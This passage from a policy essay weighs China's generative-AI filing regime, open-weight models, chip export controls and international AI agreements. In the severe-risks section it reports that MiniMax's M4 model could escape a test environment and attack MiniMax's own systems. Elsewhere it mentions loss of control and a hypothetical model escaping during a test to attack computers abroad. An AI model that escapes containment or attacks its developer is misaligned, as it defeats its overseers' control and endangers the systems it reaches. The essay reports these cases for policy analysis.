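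The Interim Measures provide for warnings, orders to correct faults and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. The CAC also runs campaigns. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that the first phase of one dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content. As late as October, only 2,200 services and applications were on the two registers, so most of those products had presumably never been registered.

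According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC may take down services that have not filed, especially popular ones, and app stores must check compliance before listing a service. Prosecutors have also charged the founder of the companion app Alien Chat over pornographic content its AI generated. The app stores probably matter most for detection, since a company that has skipped the filing will struggle to reach customers.

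It is harder to say whether any of this slowed Chinese companies down. Cui (2025) reports 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025. These totals imply that the CAC accepted about 20 filings a month in 2024 and 37 in 2025, and the rate rose to 50 in the first ten months of 2026. Approval has not become a tighter bottleneck as the industry has grown, though companies may still be waiting longer than they would like.

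The government had softened the rules to avoid that. The April 2023 draft would have required companies to ensure the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars published objections, and Baidu, which was preparing its own chatbot, quietly lobbied for changes. According to a study of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders had just learned from ChatGPT how far behind they were, and the economy was weak. Because of this competition, the final version three months later required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

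DeepSeek's R1 model reached the global frontier in early 2025, while the final rules were in force. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before deployment can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The evidence supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because nobody knows how fast the industry would have moved without the rules, and Bit Wise notes that companies may launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home. The system can therefore delay a product for Chinese consumers by months without much slowing the developer's progress.

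Foreign companies have fewer options. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple completed the filing in November 2026 for its AI features on tablets and laptops. Americans had been able to use the first of those features since 2024, though the filing may not account for all of the delay.

### Severe risks

None of the 31 risks in the standard concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. TC260's 2024 document told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for these behaviors. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translates Chinese standards, finds that they mainly reflect worry about content the Communist Party considers objectionable (CSET, 2025).

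China's regulation of AI therefore only partly answers the objection. An American who fears losing to a careless rival is probably thinking of hacking or weapons, and testing a chatbot's views on Chinese history does not address either. Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far when they write that, if caution depended on China reciprocating, "the reciprocity had already been there". China's record does rebut the claim that requiring official approval before launch ruins an AI industry. It provides much less evidence about the burden of testing for dangerous abilities, which can take far longer than asking 2,000 questions.

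Chinese officials have started to pay more attention to severe risks. A 2025 safety framework covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that it is not binding. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a third version of the framework in September 2026, along with warnings from the AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark.

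Binding rules have not followed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law's new AI clause created no new legal requirements. A major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). The country's planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up AI legislation, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China still has no national AI law.

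For now, Chinese companies decide for themselves what to do about a dangerous model, as American ones do. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that MiniMax found its new M4 model could break some published encryption schemes, escape from a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek has also published a policy with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Both steps are welcome, but no outside authority appears to have required either.

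### Models that nobody can recall

Many of the best Chinese models have downloadable weights. The CAC can suspend a chatbot in China, but it can't delete copies of the model from computers in Brazil or Texas. The Interim Measures protect only the public in mainland China. Some of the safeguards in the standard, such as keyword filters, bans for abusive users and staff who monitor the service, are part of the company's website or app and do not come with the downloaded weights.

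American companies have adopted these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are unlikely to be typical, but the change is very large.

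The order against Claude Fable 5 gave Chinese companies a selling point. The day after Anthropic switched the model off, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so only the marketing could have been a response to it. Still, customers who had lost Fable 5 could replace it with a model that no government can shut down.

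This is the best evidence for the objection. A checkpoint in one country can protect people from that country's developers and from services sold there, but it cannot stop a criminal from downloading a dangerous file from another country.

A government can still control what legitimate businesses do with foreign weights. The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A broader rule could require any company that serves the public to use a model that has passed a test, wherever it comes from. China's 2024 document already included a similar provision, under which companies that built on another firm's model were to choose one on file with the authorities. Regulators could enforce such a rule against Airbnb, which they can find and hold to account, but not against someone who runs the model on a rented server to hack hospitals.

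To prevent that, somebody has to stop the weights from being published, and the developer's own government is best placed to do it. The Chinese government may be acquiring the power to do so. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes a proposal to put 23 AI technologies under export control while leaving some digital services outside the controls on large models. But Concordia AI reads the plan as "not the end of open weight", and export controls usually serve a country's own advantage, so they would not necessarily hold back the models most dangerous to foreigners.

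### Access to markets

Without a treaty, a country can set conditions for foreign developers that want to sell there, as China did for Apple and the EU does under the AI Act. This works best against companies that would lose the most if they were shut out of the market.

How much they must stand to lose depends on the payoffs. In the example of A and B, B earns 14 by shipping early while A tests, and 10 by testing. B would earn more by testing if shipping early shut it out of a market that supplied more than 29% of the 14. A single medium-sized country can rarely threaten a loss that large, but the EU, Britain and Japan together might. A developer that releases its model weights for free and earns its money at home has little foreign income to lose.

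Governments would also have to set the same requirements. The British think tank Chatham House observes that the "Brussels effect", by which other countries copy European standards, has yet to appear in AI, and that middle powers worried about their access to the technology are less willing to adopt strict rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) offers a more hopeful view. It analyses 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and finds that the bodies disagree about methods but increasingly want similar results, such as AI decisions that people can examine and contest. Countries could therefore accept one another's checks without identical laws. But governments would find it much harder to shut out a popular product than to agree on priorities in a document.

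### Chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and buildings too large to hide. A large data centre is therefore fairly similar to a uranium enrichment plant, although Koonin finds nothing in AI comparable to one.

The United States already uses this leverage. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that month that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

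Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that three years of chip controls did not create a lasting gap with China and may have pushed it to build a cheaper industry of its own. When Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its developers from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not rushing to build the most powerful AI regardless of the consequences, but it could equally be a sign that China is preparing for a longer race.

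The larger problem for a checkpoint is that these controls depend on a company's nationality, not its conduct. Moonshot can't get more chips by testing its models more carefully, and a developer short of computing power has a reason to use less of it for safety tests. Chips could support a checkpoint if suppliers sold them on condition that the buyer accepted inspections, but Washington would have to offer China chips it now withholds. The offer would also lose value each year as Huawei's chips improved.

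### Agreements between governments

Chatham House thinks enforceable agreements are not politically feasible at present. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. International bodies have no power to punish either country. Agreements also face a practical obstacle, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, because no single American institution is clearly responsible for testing frontier models or deciding on their release, and China has a similar problem.

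According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the leaders of the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel would require far less trust than inspections, because neither side would have to show its weights. It would also be useful, because a model that escapes during a test in one country may attack computers in another.

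On 30 November, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China are both members and Britain's government institute has experience testing frontier models.

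But the G20 works by consensus and cannot penalise a member that breaks a commitment. Chatham House warns that such negotiations tend to settle on whatever the most reluctant party will accept. Disclosure of incidents might survive, but independent checks are more likely to be weakened, because they too could involve access to weights and training, which China objects to. Business Quarter also reports that Burnham wants international agreement before a British AI bill, so Britain would be asking others to accept principles before it had a law of its own.

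Verification is easier for models with downloadable weights. A British laboratory can test a published Chinese model without Beijing's permission, and a Chinese laboratory can do the same with an American model. China and its rivals could therefore check whether published models meet an agreed standard without sending inspectors. The test would come too late to recall a model that failed, but a government that had signed the standard would find it harder to let the same developer publish its next model unchecked. For models that companies keep on their own servers or have not yet released, governments would still need inspectors or a great deal of trust.

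Chatham House expects a durable system to emerge, if at all, in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. Governments could then act faster if they already exchanged incident reports and recognised one another's tests.
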